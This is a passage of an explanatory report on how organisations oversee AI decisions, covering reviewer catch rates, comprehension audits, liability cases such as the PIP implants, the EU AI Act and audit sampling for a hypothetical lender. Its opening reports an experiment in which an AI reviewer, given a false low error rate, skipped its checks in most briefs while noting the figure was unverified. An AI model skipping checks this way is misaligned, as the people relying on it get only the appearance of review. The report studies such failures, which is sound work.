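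Lijo planted a wrong figure in 30% of the draft briefs. When he told the AI reviewer the true rate, no errors got through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and nine briefs went out with a wrong figure. Adding an instruction to treat such claims as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI noted that the 3% was unverified but still checked nothing.

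The reviewer corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error. Its mistake was to rely on the 3%, which, under its instructions, implied skipping the check. The experiment shows that one wrong number in its settings can make a capable reviewer nearly useless. It covers one model, a simple task and planted errors, so it does not show how often AI reviewers fail in practice.

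### Testing whether staff understand the work

Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. Bodkin and colleagues point out that "led" means the AI did most of a task while a person supervised, corrected and approved it. The person could do all of that without being able to explain the result. ISO/IEC 42001 certification, which Anthropic and OpenAI both hold, does not test whether people can explain the results either.

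Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose comprehension audits, which test whether the people responsible for a piece of AI-produced work understand it. The auditors need expert technical knowledge of the field and extended access to the company. They pick one piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains a model, either at random or because something suggests that nobody looked at it closely. They study the code, experiments and decisions before telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice.

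The meeting resembles a doctoral oral examination and might last up to 90 minutes. The team has to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it could fail. They may use AI to find and display documents but not to produce answers. Only one person in the room needs to be able to answer each question. Nobody has to explain a neural network's behaviour beyond what the industry generally understands.

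The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail, based on what the team understood when it approved the work. After a fail, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work until the team has filled the gap in its understanding. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything. Teams can appeal to a review board, and the company may not punish individuals for a poor result.

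A fairly small number of audits could detect a widespread problem. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one. If only 5% would fail, the same chance would take 90 audits. A pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, as long as our lender's officers spend on one month's applications. That doesn't include the time to set up access and train the auditors.

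A pass would show that somebody understood the work, not that the work is right. The proposed grading rules do not count errors of scientific judgement as failures of comprehension. But a fail would mean that the team's approval had been close to worthless as a safeguard.

Some researchers would rather let AI check AI and do without human understanding. Bodkin and colleagues answer that nobody has yet shown such checks to be adequate, and Lijo's experiment gives some reason to agree. They worry more that companies will blame engineers for failing to understand work that managers pushed them to delegate, so they grade teams and forbid punishment. They also expect competition between companies to create pressure for weaker audits, and acknowledge that comprehension audits would face the same conflicts of interest and shortage of qualified auditors as other audits of frontier developers.

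Nobody has tried a comprehension audit yet. Bodkin and colleagues concede that if a pilot found no failures, either staff understand their work or the audit is too easy. The auditors could tell which by also questioning engineers who had read only an AI's summary of the work. If those engineers passed too, the audit would be too easy.

A lender could apply the idea on a smaller scale by asking the team that maintains its credit model to explain how the system recognises two entries for the same debt. If nobody can, the lender's officers will probably keep finding double-counted car loans one at a time.

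### What can move to a process audit

If our lender's officers spend six minutes on each file and catch errors at the 44% rate from the experiment with teaching videos, they spend 1,000 hours catching 176 errors, or about 5.7 hours per error. This excludes the time spent rechecking files that they wrongly question. If correcting a wrong decision later takes less staff time than that, a manager who counts only staff time would no longer have officers review every file. That manager would be ignoring the harm to the applicant who lost a house because of the refusal.

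Lijo's experiment includes a case in which an organisation could have skipped review. Before he planted any errors, the AI that drafted the briefs had made none in 140 attempts. That puts its error rate below about 2.1% with 95% confidence, under the 4.5% at which checking becomes worthwhile. But Lijo knew this only because somebody had checked all 140 drafts. Our lender's AI gets 4% of applications wrong, and the lender would have to decide openly that this rate is acceptable.

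If an organisation stops reviewing every output, auditors can help make sure that the remaining checks are sound. In Lijo's experiment, an auditor could have asked where the 3% came from and when anyone last measured it. Auditors can also examine whether the organisation tests its automated reviewers with planted errors, including omissions, and whether someone looks at a random sample of what those reviewers let through.

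Auditors cannot replace a person who steps in before an output takes effect. If our lender relied on an annual audit instead of its officers, the audit might find the fault that caused loans to be counted twice and protect next year's applicants, but the applicants it affected this year would already have been refused. The delay matters even more when an agent can delete a database in seconds. Where the law requires a person to take a meaningful part in a decision, an automated check does not meet the requirement, however well it is audited.

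The lender would also lose information that officers discover by phoning applicants and that isn't in any log, such as the parental leave. To measure its 4% error rate, the lender relies on underwriters who can work out the right answer from a file, and they may gradually lose that ability if they stop deciding cases.

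## Who answers when an AI decision causes harm

Suppose one of the applicants whose car loan the system counted twice was buying a house. The system marked her application for refusal, a loan officer signed the refusal letter after a minute and a half, and another buyer got the house. The lender had bought the credit model from a provider and held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The officer, the officer's managers, the lender, the provider and the certification body could each have done something to prevent this, and each can blame another.

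### One refusal and five parties

The officer answers to a manager, who can retrain, discipline or dismiss them. The applicant will rarely get anything from the officer personally. If she has a legal claim, it will usually be against the lender, because employers are generally liable for mistakes their staff make at work.

The lender cannot pass the blame to the software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected a similar attempt by Air Canada, whose website chatbot had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

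Managers can be personally liable too, at least in British finance, where regulators can penalise a senior manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a failure in their own area. In 2023 they fined the former chief information officer of the bank TSB £81,620 over a botched computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. He had not made sure that the bank properly supervised its main supplier. A head of credit risk who never asked the provider how its model handles duplicate debts could be in a similar position, though a regulator would be unlikely to pursue a single wrong refusal of credit.

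The provider and the certification body have contracts with the lender, not with the applicant. The lender may be able to recover some of its losses from the provider if their contract allows it. The certification body promised to examine how the lender manages its AI. If it did that competently, it can say that it never vouched for any single decision.

Who answers for the harm depends partly on which check the lender relied on. Output review leaves the reviewer's name on the file, while a process audit directs attention to the organisation, which can reply that it followed its procedures.

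### The person whose name is on the file

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame an operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator had little control over. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame for the failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

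One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but plant managers had put up with clogged filters for weeks, and the control room's designers had given little thought to the people who would use it in an emergency.

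Elish chose famous accidents to illustrate the idea, so they do not show how often operators get more blame than they deserve. The operators in those accidents did make mistakes. The concept is most useful as a reminder to ask who else could have prevented the harm. That question is more pressing when policies require human oversight because, as the researcher Ben Green argues, such policies can shift blame onto front-line staff.

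Responsibility is harder to assign in the case of the Uber self-driving test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, and that Uber had switched off the car's automatic emergency braking during self-driving and had done little to keep its drivers attentive. The driver was at fault, but Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

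Our loan officer could easily be in the same position. The lender may have wanted a signature on each refusal partly to keep the decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR. When the applicant complains, that signature makes it look as though an individual considered her case and got it wrong.

### Lawyers and invented citations

Courts have more experience than anyone else in deciding what a person is responsible for after signing an AI's work. Lawyers and people representing themselves have filed documents that cite cases an AI invented. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in which courts dealt with such material. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

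The number of cases has begun to fall. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools. This follows a steep rise. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported in June that cases had increased eightfold in a year. Charlotin does not think the total is large, all things considered. Nobody knows how many filings used AI without anyone noticing a problem, so the database cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

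Most entries in the database do not record a lawyer being punished. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October and found 1,492 American entries. Of these, 885 involved people without a lawyer and 587 involved a lawyer. Only 116 of the 587, about a fifth, recorded a professional sanction. Among entries that gave a sum of money, the median was $3,000, although one case reached $110,204.

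Some courts have gone beyond fines. In June 2026 a US appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months, and in November the European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer whose submission was full of errors (So, 2026, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*).

American courts generally hold the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for it, whatever tool produced the text. They have done so even when the tool came from an established legal publisher. The rule is strict but easy to follow, because anyone can look up a case and see whether it exists. Checking 20 citations at five minutes each would take less than two hours.

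### When it is fair to blame the reviewer

Blaming reviewers is fair to the extent that they controlled the result, could have known it was wrong, and had time to find out. Lawyers usually meet all three conditions because they choose whether to use AI and what to file, can look up the cited cases, and can often ask the court for more time.

How much time a lawyer has to check a brief can affect whether he is sanctioned. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which three lawyers' brief cited authorities that an AI had made up. The judge found that all three had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute. He also accepted responsibility for the errors, which may have helped him as much as the lack of time. Other courts have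 said they would probably have been more lenient if the lawyers had been candid.

Time pressure does not excuse every failure to check, however. AFP found that it contributes to the problem, but quotes the American judge Scott Schlegel as saying, "Just do your job and read the cases." Lawyers who leave no time for checking have usually made that choice themselves, whereas loan officers rarely control how many applications they have to review.

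Our officer controlled this one refusal but not the choice of model, the screen or the workload. If the screen showed only the score and "high existing debt", the officer could not have known about the duplicate without opening another system, and at 96 seconds a file there was hardly time for that. On these facts, most of the responsibility belongs to the managers who chose the screen and set the pace.

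Suppose instead that the officer had ten minutes and the credit file was open, showing the same loan under two reference numbers. The lender had also warned staff the week before that the system sometimes double-counted debts. An officer who signed without looking would then deserve much of the blame, even though the model was badly designed.

If trained officers working carefully catch 44% of wrong outputs, an officer who misses one has done what most colleagues would have done. Courts judge negligence roughly by how a reasonable person would have behaved, so a miss alone is weak evidence of carelessness. A manager who knows the 44% figure and still tells the board that every refusal gets a reliable human check is easier to blame than the officer.

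### Following a standard as a defence

The lender will probably point to its certificate, its risk assessment and its training records. These show that it took some care, which is relevant if the applicant has to prove carelessness. But courts do not usually treat compliance with a standard as conclusive. In a 1932 American case, *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held these owners liable because an entire industry can fall short of reasonable care.

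Some legislators have given AI companies more protection than this. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain uses of AI, including developing or deploying it with intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company can escape liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk.

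To be protected, a company must therefore have found the problem as well as adopted the NIST framework. The act offers similar protection to companies that find violations through testing or feedback from others. This gives companies a reason to look for faults. Without such a rule, a lawyer might advise a company not to test for discrimination, in case the results later appeared in court.

The NIST framework comes with no certificate and sets no fixed limit on risk, so when a company's defence rests on "substantial" compliance with it, the dispute could depend on how much paperwork the company can produce. Colorado's AI law, as first passed in 2024, offered a similar defence and named ISO/IEC 42001 alongside the NIST framework. That standard also lets a lender choose its own tolerance for error, so the lender could help write the rules that others would use to judge it.

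The Texan act would not help our applicant anyway, because counting a car loan twice is a mistake, not intentional discrimination. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and must normally give a company 60 days to fix the problem first. A defence based on a framework makes more sense against fines like these than against compensation. Fines are meant to change behaviour, and a company that finds and fixes its own faults is already behaving as the state wants. Compensation is for a person's loss, which good company procedures do not reduce once it has happened.

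### A certified factory and its breast implants

The French breast implants mentioned earlier are the fullest test so far of what an auditor owes the public when a certified organisation causes harm. To save money, the manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), filled many of its implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. It bought this silicone off the books and falsified invoices. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, puts worldwide sales at nearly a million implants between 2001 and 2010 and the number of victims at about 400,000, most of them in Latin America.

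EU law required an outside body to assess PIP before it could sell implants in Europe, so PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, such a body had to inspect the manufacturer's quality system, examine the product's design file, and monitor whether the manufacturer kept to the approved system. This was largely a process audit, and a manufacturer that passed could put the European CE mark on its implants.

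TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, according to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, while *Le Quotidien du Médecin* counts 13 checks between October 1997 and January 2010. TÜV announced the visits in advance, never physically examined an implant, and kept confirming that PIP met the rules. After a tip-off in 2009, French inspectors arrived in March 2010 and found the fraud. PIP went bankrupt that year, and its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, was later sentenced to four years in prison.

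Many women sued TÜV because they could get no money from PIP. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German who received her implants in 2008, claimed €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had inspected delivery notes and invoices. Germany's highest civil court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law had required TÜV to do.

In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a certifier like TÜV had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test implants or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take every step necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that the certifier's role was to protect patients, not only to get products onto the market. It left each country to decide when a certifier that culpably failed in its duties must compensate patients.

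The German court then rejected Ms Schmitt's claim. It could not conclude from her submissions that TÜV knew or should have known about the fraud before she received her implants. French courts took longer and disagreed with each other.

| Date | Court | Decision about TÜV |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Liable; about €3,000 in interim damages for each of nearly 1,600 women |
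| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Not liable; nothing had given it reason to make extra checks |
| January 2017 | Toulon commercial court | Liable in a second case, with more than 20,000 women |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court | Overturned the 2015 ruling and ordered a new trial |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | Liable, but only for September 2006 to April 2010 |
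| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Liability confirmed; time limit overturned; remaining questions sent to the Lyon appeal court |

The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) found TÜV at fault in supervising the quality system, and found that this had helped keep unsafe implants on the market. It awarded provisional sums of €3,000 to €6,000. The period of liability led the court to reject the claims of several hundred of the 2,500 women involved, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported at the time.

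The Cour de cassation (2023) explained that several signs should have made TÜV suspicious and together justified an unannounced visit. TÜV's auditors had seen purchase orders for the approved gel, and the quantities were too small for the number of implants that PIP was making. PIP had bought none in 2004. The auditors had also recorded serious and repeated problems with sterilisation and the handling of complaints, but played them down and recommended keeping the certificate. They had become increasingly close to the company. In a second ruling that day, the Cour de cassation (2023) referred to a finding that an audit in November 2004 should have picked up the inconsistent stock records.

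Verbruggen and van Leeuwen doubted that announced visits could ever reveal such a fraud, and wrote that TÜV had never audited PIP's business records. But the French court found that the auditors did have access to the relevant figures. To detect the fraud, TÜV only had to compare the gel coming into the factory with the implants going out.

TÜV had some reasonable arguments. It was itself a victim, since PIP's founder was also convicted of defrauding it. Its lawyer objected that the courts were pursuing the company that checked PIP's procedures when PIP had committed the deception. Courts risk making certifiers pay mainly because they still have money. The French rulings deal with this risk fairly well by making TÜV answer for signs that it saw and discounted. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) describes rulings from January and June 2024 in which French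 courts continued in the same direction. The EU has also tightened its medical device rules since the scandal, and now requires certifiers to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

The lender's certification body could face a problem like the missing gel. Suppose its auditors find a record showing that one officer signed 300 refusals in a day, although the procedure requires a full reading of each file. They can see that the record doesn't fit the procedure without re-deciding any loans. They would be acting as TÜV's auditors did if they noted the mismatch as a minor point and renewed the certificate.

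The applicant would find it much harder to make the lender's auditors pay. The law required TÜV's check in order to protect patients, whereas the lender chose to seek its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and no law says the audit is meant to protect applicants. The applicant also hasn't suffered an injury or years of anxiety about one. French and German courts reached opposite results over the same factory, so she could not predict how the outcome would vary between countries.

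### The provider's duties and the deployer's

The EU's AI Act is meant to establish each party's duties in advance. Its high-risk category includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, so the Act would cover our lender's model if the lender operated in the EU.

| Article | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Identify, test for and reduce risks throughout the system's life |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it |
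| 17 | Provider | Run a quality management system that sets out who is responsible for what |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers with authority and support, monitor the system, keep its logs |
| 43 | Provider | Have the system assessed against the rules before selling it |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use |

The double-counted loan shows how the division of responsibility would work. If the provider never considered that two credit agencies might report the same debt, it may have breached Article 9. If the officer's screen made the duplicate impossible to see, the provider may have breached Article 14. If the screen showed the duplicate but the lender gave the officer 96 seconds and no training, the lender may have breached Article 26. The provider and the lender could easily both be at fault, and each would then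 have an incentive to emphasise the other's failure.

A lender that builds its own model is both provider and deployer. A lender that buys a model can become its provider by putting its own name on the model or substantially modifying it.

Fines under the act would fall on the provider or the lender, not the officer. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says exactly who the required human is. She suspects companies will often use people they already had, including former staff who return as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. Article 26 lists the qualities the person needs but leaves the choice to the deployer. That seems sensible, since the deployer can then be held accountable for its choice.

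For credit models, Article 43 lets the provider carry out the assessment itself. No outside body has to examine the system, so in this respect the applicant has less protection than PIP's patients had on paper.

She would also have to wait until 2 December 2027, when the duties for credit models and other stand-alone high-risk systems start to apply. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law published in July postponed them. The duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

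Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a particular type and model by then can keep selling more. A provider could therefore sell its credit model to one lender in November 2027 and to others for years afterwards without meeting the new requirements. This spares companies the cost of redoing old systems, but it also gives them a reason not to improve the design. Whether monthly retraining counts as a significant change will matter a lot to lenders. Systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

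### Claims for compensation

The AI Act provides for fines but not for compensation to victims. A new EU Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, will help some of them. It makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. The maker of a defective product has to pay for the harm it causes, even if the maker was careful.

A patient whose cancer went untreated because of defective scan-reading software could sue its maker under this law. The patient would still have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The maker cannot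 avoid liability by showing that it held a certificate, but it has a defence if legal requirements caused the defect.

The directive does not help the applicant who lost a house, because it does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally. The European Commission had proposed a separate law to make it easier to sue over AI when somebody was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

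If she lives in the EU, her best claim may come from data protection law. The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, and a record that shows one car loan as two is inaccurate. She can claim compensation from the lender for financial loss or distress if she proves a breach, the harm and the link between them. The lender can avoid paying only by proving that it was in no way responsible. The link could be hard to prove, because the lender may say it would have refused her anyway.

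### Judging people by their method or their results

Threatening the officer with blame might at least make the next review more careful. Psychologists have tested this and found that the effect depends on what people have to answer for and when they learn that they will have to answer for it.

In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), students did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from over-relying on the aid. Students answerable for other parts of the task showed no such improvement. If our lender judges its officers on how many files they finish, it should not expect them to become better at catching errors.

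Researchers also distinguish between outcome accountability, in which people answer for their results, and process accountability, in which they answer for how they reached them. Simonson and Staw (1992) had students decide how to spend a company's marketing budget after an earlier choice of theirs had gone badly. Students who expected others to judge the outcome tended to put more money into the failing choice than those who expected to explain their reasoning. A loan officer who fears punishment for a wrong refusal may likewise defend it when the applicant appeals, instead of reconsidering it.

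In a 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability makes people think more self-critically only when they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience that cares about accuracy and has not made its own view known. If officers have to explain themselves to a manager who they know wants refusals confirmed quickly, they will mostly learn to agree. If they find out about the scrutiny only after signing, they will look for reasons why they were right.

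A much longer experiment complicates the earlier view that these findings favour judging people by their process. Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to answer for their process, their outcomes, both or neither. Forecasters who answered for outcomes were more accurate than those who answered for process, and their lead grew over time, but the process group was better at sharing knowledge that helped others. Those who answered for both got some of each benefit.

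The forecasters learned how their predictions turned out, which probably explains a good part of the difference. A loan officer almost never learns that a refusal was wrong, because the applicant goes elsewhere. The lender could provide that feedback by planting errors, and could then judge officers on the share they catch over many planted errors. In real cases, it could judge them on whether they opened the file and gave a proper reason. Dismissing an officer over a single miss would mostly punish bad luck. None of these experiments involved loan officers or modern AI, so the lender would have to find out whether its own staff respond the same way.

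### The missing records

All of these ways of holding somebody responsible require evidence of what happened. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, points out that the organisation with a duty to explain an AI decision often lacks it. An AI lending decision, for example, may involve the lender's own rules, a provider's model, a cloud company and several data sources. The lender's logs typically record what went into the AI service and what came out, but may not record the model version, the settings, the thresholds, or what other software did to the result afterwards.

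The applicant's refusal might have come from a duplicated entry at a credit agency, a fault in the provider's file-merging software, or a setting the lender changed in the spring. Each explanation would implicate a different party. If the provider has updated the model since then, running her application again may produce an approval without showing why she was refused.

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by another company, Dun & Bradstreet, had found her credit inadequate. She spent years trying to find out how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed trade secrets, a regulator or a court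 would have to see them and weigh both sides' interests.

A right to an explanation is of little use if the records no longer exist. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, although financial rules may require a lender to keep them longer. Someone who learns of the duplicate debt a year later, when another bank mentions it, could find that the logs have been deleted if the lender kept them only for the minimum period.

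Ms Schmitt lost her first case in Germany partly because she lacked evidence. PIP had used the industrial gel at random, so only a test could show what her implants contained, and she had not had them tested after the operation. A loan applicant has nothing to test, so the lender would have to keep a record for her of the model version, the data, the settings and what the officer opened before signing. The lender can require the provider by contract to keep records too, but it has to negotiate that before buying the model, while the provider still wants the sale.

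## How the two checks are combined

The records that would help a refused applicant prove her case also let an auditor judge whether the lender's officers actually review the AI's outputs. An organisation can therefore connect output review and process audits so that each supplies evidence for the other. Some researchers and regulators would instead rely much less on people reviewing individual outputs.

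### Whether one check can replace the other

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues in detail for moving responsibility away from individual reviewers. Green collected 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably provide any of these kinds of oversight.

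Green also objects that the promise of human oversight makes flawed systems easier to adopt. Austria's public employment service, for example, praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics pointed to its limits. In Green's view, some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be unjust even with an accurate system and excellent overseers, and good oversight would only make them harder to oppose.

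Green's alternative, "institutional oversight", has two stages. An agency would first have to justify in writing its use of an algorithm for the decision, and show by experiment that people can oversee the algorithm. The public or a democratically accountable body would then have to approve the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, approves surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would monitor how staff use the algorithm, for instance by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

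Green would not replace reviewers with auditors, and writes that the answer is "certainly not to simply remove human oversight". The proposal mainly shifts the burden of proof to the organisation. Our lender would have to measure its officers' catch rate before relying on them, and a rate of 44% would count against the plan. A private lender has no city council to approve its model, so its board or regulator would have to. Any auditor could still check whether the lender had tested its reviewers first, which none of the regulations Green examined required.

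Some financial regulators have similar doubts. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, suggested in May 2026 that retaining overall accountability was more important. Banks and insurers had already told the Bank of England (2026) that AI agents were making it harder to keep a human in the loop. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what the systems can do. These firms would save money if they needed fewer reviewers, but they may still be right about agents.

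Regulators still support human oversight. On the day Alexander's article appeared, Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reported that the European Banking Authority was meeting national authorities to make sure that bankers adequately oversee AI's work. The FSB's June consultation lists human oversight among 12 sound practices, alongside governance and accountability, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026).

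There are good reasons to keep individual review even if it catches few errors. An auditor who examines a lender months after it refuses someone a loan cannot hear the applicant's objection, explain the refusal or reverse it. The auditor also would not find facts such as the applicant's recent parental leave in the lender's records.

Much of the research behind Green's argument tests people who second-guess an algorithm with little or no extra information. On appeal, though, the applicant brings the reviewer new evidence, and people seem to improve on AI most when they have information it lacks. Green rightly points out that appeals put the burden on people the decision has already harmed, and that many of them will never appeal. That is a reason for the lender to look for errors itself as well as hearing appeals.

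### How much an auditor can rely on the lender's own checks

An auditor who trusts an organisation's own checks can examine fewer cases. Financial auditors describe this trade-off with a formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor gives a clean opinion despite a serious problem. Inherent risk is the chance that the problem would exist if nobody checked for it. Control risk is the chance that the organisation's own checks fail to prevent or correct it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests then miss it.

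Suppose an investor wants to buy the lender's loans and asks an auditor to confirm that fewer than 1% of the decisions the lender sends out are wrong. The lender's own policy sets the limit at 5%, and a standard ISO/IEC 42001 audit would not test the 1% limit. The auditor plans to re-decide a random sample of files and will give a clean opinion only if every decision in the sample was right. The auditor accepts an audit risk of 5% and sets inherent risk at 100% because the AI alone gets 4% of applications wrong, which is above the 1% limit.

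If the auditor does not rely on the lender's checks at all, control risk is also 100%, so detection risk must be 5%. By the calculation behind the rule of three, the auditor then needs a sample of 299 files with no errors. The auditor needs fewer files if they trust the officers.

| Control risk | Detection risk the auditor can accept | Error-free sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 299 |
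| 50% | 10% | 230 |
| 20% | 25% | 138 |

At 30 minutes a file, cutting the sample from 299 to 138 would save about 80 hours. But if the officers' checks are worthless and the true error rate is just at the limit, the smaller sample leaves an audit risk of 25%, five times the target. Higher error rates are easier to detect. If 2.24% of decisions were wrong, there would be only about a 4% chance that all 138 files were right.

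Control risk is the risk that the error rate after review is still above the investor's limit. It is not the share of errors that officers miss, so a catch rate of 44% does not make control risk 56%. If officers review every file and somebody correctly resolves their doubts, the error rate falls from 4% to 2.24%, which is still above the limit. The control has failed for this purpose, and the auditor should give it no credit. Officers would have to catch at least 75% of the errors to bring the rate down to 1%.

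Planted errors could show whether they do. If officers caught 130 of the 150 errors planted in a quarter, their true catch rate on such errors would very likely be above 80%. The auditor might then reasonably set control risk at 20%, though no formula converts a catch rate into a level of control risk.

The auditor also must not treat the officers' failures and the sample's failures as independent when they are not. The formula is correct only if detection risk means the chance of missing a problem that the officers have already missed, and those problems tend to be the hard ones. Suppose half of the missed errors involve forged payslips that look perfect on the screen, and the auditor uses the same screen. The auditor can then recognise errors in only 0.5% of files instead of 1%, so a sample of 138 would show no errors about half the time. Audit risk would be 20% of 50%, or 10%, twice the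 target.

A common cause can also raise several risks at once. If the lender introduces a new model in its busiest month, the model may make more errors when the officers have least time to find them. An auditor who used the catch rate from a quiet month would be too optimistic about both the model and the officers, so the auditor would need to sample the busy month separately. Independent evidence helps with forged documents, so the auditor might phone employers instead of rereading the payslips.

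### A monthly loop for the lender

The lender can make the two checks support each other by passing the results of each step to someone who must act on them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* divides this work into real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of patterns that may require a redesign, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. Its main practical point is that each task needs a named owner. Our lender might divide the work like this:

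| Step | What happens | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted review | Officers check 1,500 doubtful or high-stakes decisions a month before the letters go out | Head of lending |
| Random review | Underwriters decide 300 random files afresh, without seeing the score | Quality manager outside the lending team |
| Seeded errors | Officers receive 50 altered files among the real ones | Quality manager |
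| Disagreement log | Staff record both answers, the final decision and the reason | Quality manager |
| Thresholds | Results beyond set limits trigger a system test or a halt | Head of credit risk |
| System test | Analysts look for the same fault across all applications | Model validation team |
| Corrective action | Staff fix the cause and reopen affected applications | Owner of the credit model, with the provider |
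| Yearly audit | Auditors re-decide a sample of reviewed cases and check the other steps | Internal audit, reporting to the board |

Suppose the 1,500 files targeted by the routing rule contain half of the month's 400 errors. At a 44% catch rate, officers would find 88 of them and would also question 130 correct decisions. At ten minutes for each targeted or seeded file and 30 minutes for each random file or second look, the work would take about 520 hours. Reviewing all 10,000 files at six minutes each would catch 176 errors but take nearly 1,570 hours, including second looks.

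Targeted review alone therefore corrects fewer mistakes than reviewing everything, but the loop can make up for this by removing the causes of mistakes. If double-counted debts produce 100 of the 400 errors, and the routing rule flags half of those, about 22 of the 88 corrections will list "duplicate debt" as the reason. A reader of the log should notice this within a month. A system test could then search a year of applications for pairs of debts with the same amount and start date, and might find about 1,200 wrong outputs, most of which no officer had caught. Fixing the fault would prevent 100 errors a month, more than the 88 that officers correct by hand.

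The lender uses the random files to measure the error rate and to test the routing rule. About six of the 12 errors expected in these files should be in ones the rule flagged. If, month after month, the lender finds only two or three errors in the flagged files, the rule is missing more errors than the lender assumed.

The lender should choose its thresholds before it sees the results, or managers will be tempted to make excuses for each bad month. Suppose 20 or more errors in the 300 random files trigger a system test. If the true error rate is still 4%, this will happen by chance in about 2% of months, or once every four years. But if the rate has risen to 6%, the lender has only a 35% chance of noticing in any one month. It could also run a system test whenever a quarter's 900 files contain 48 or more errors. This would detect the rise about 82% of the time, with a false alarm in about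 3% of quarters. These figures assume that the underwriters recognise every error in the sample.

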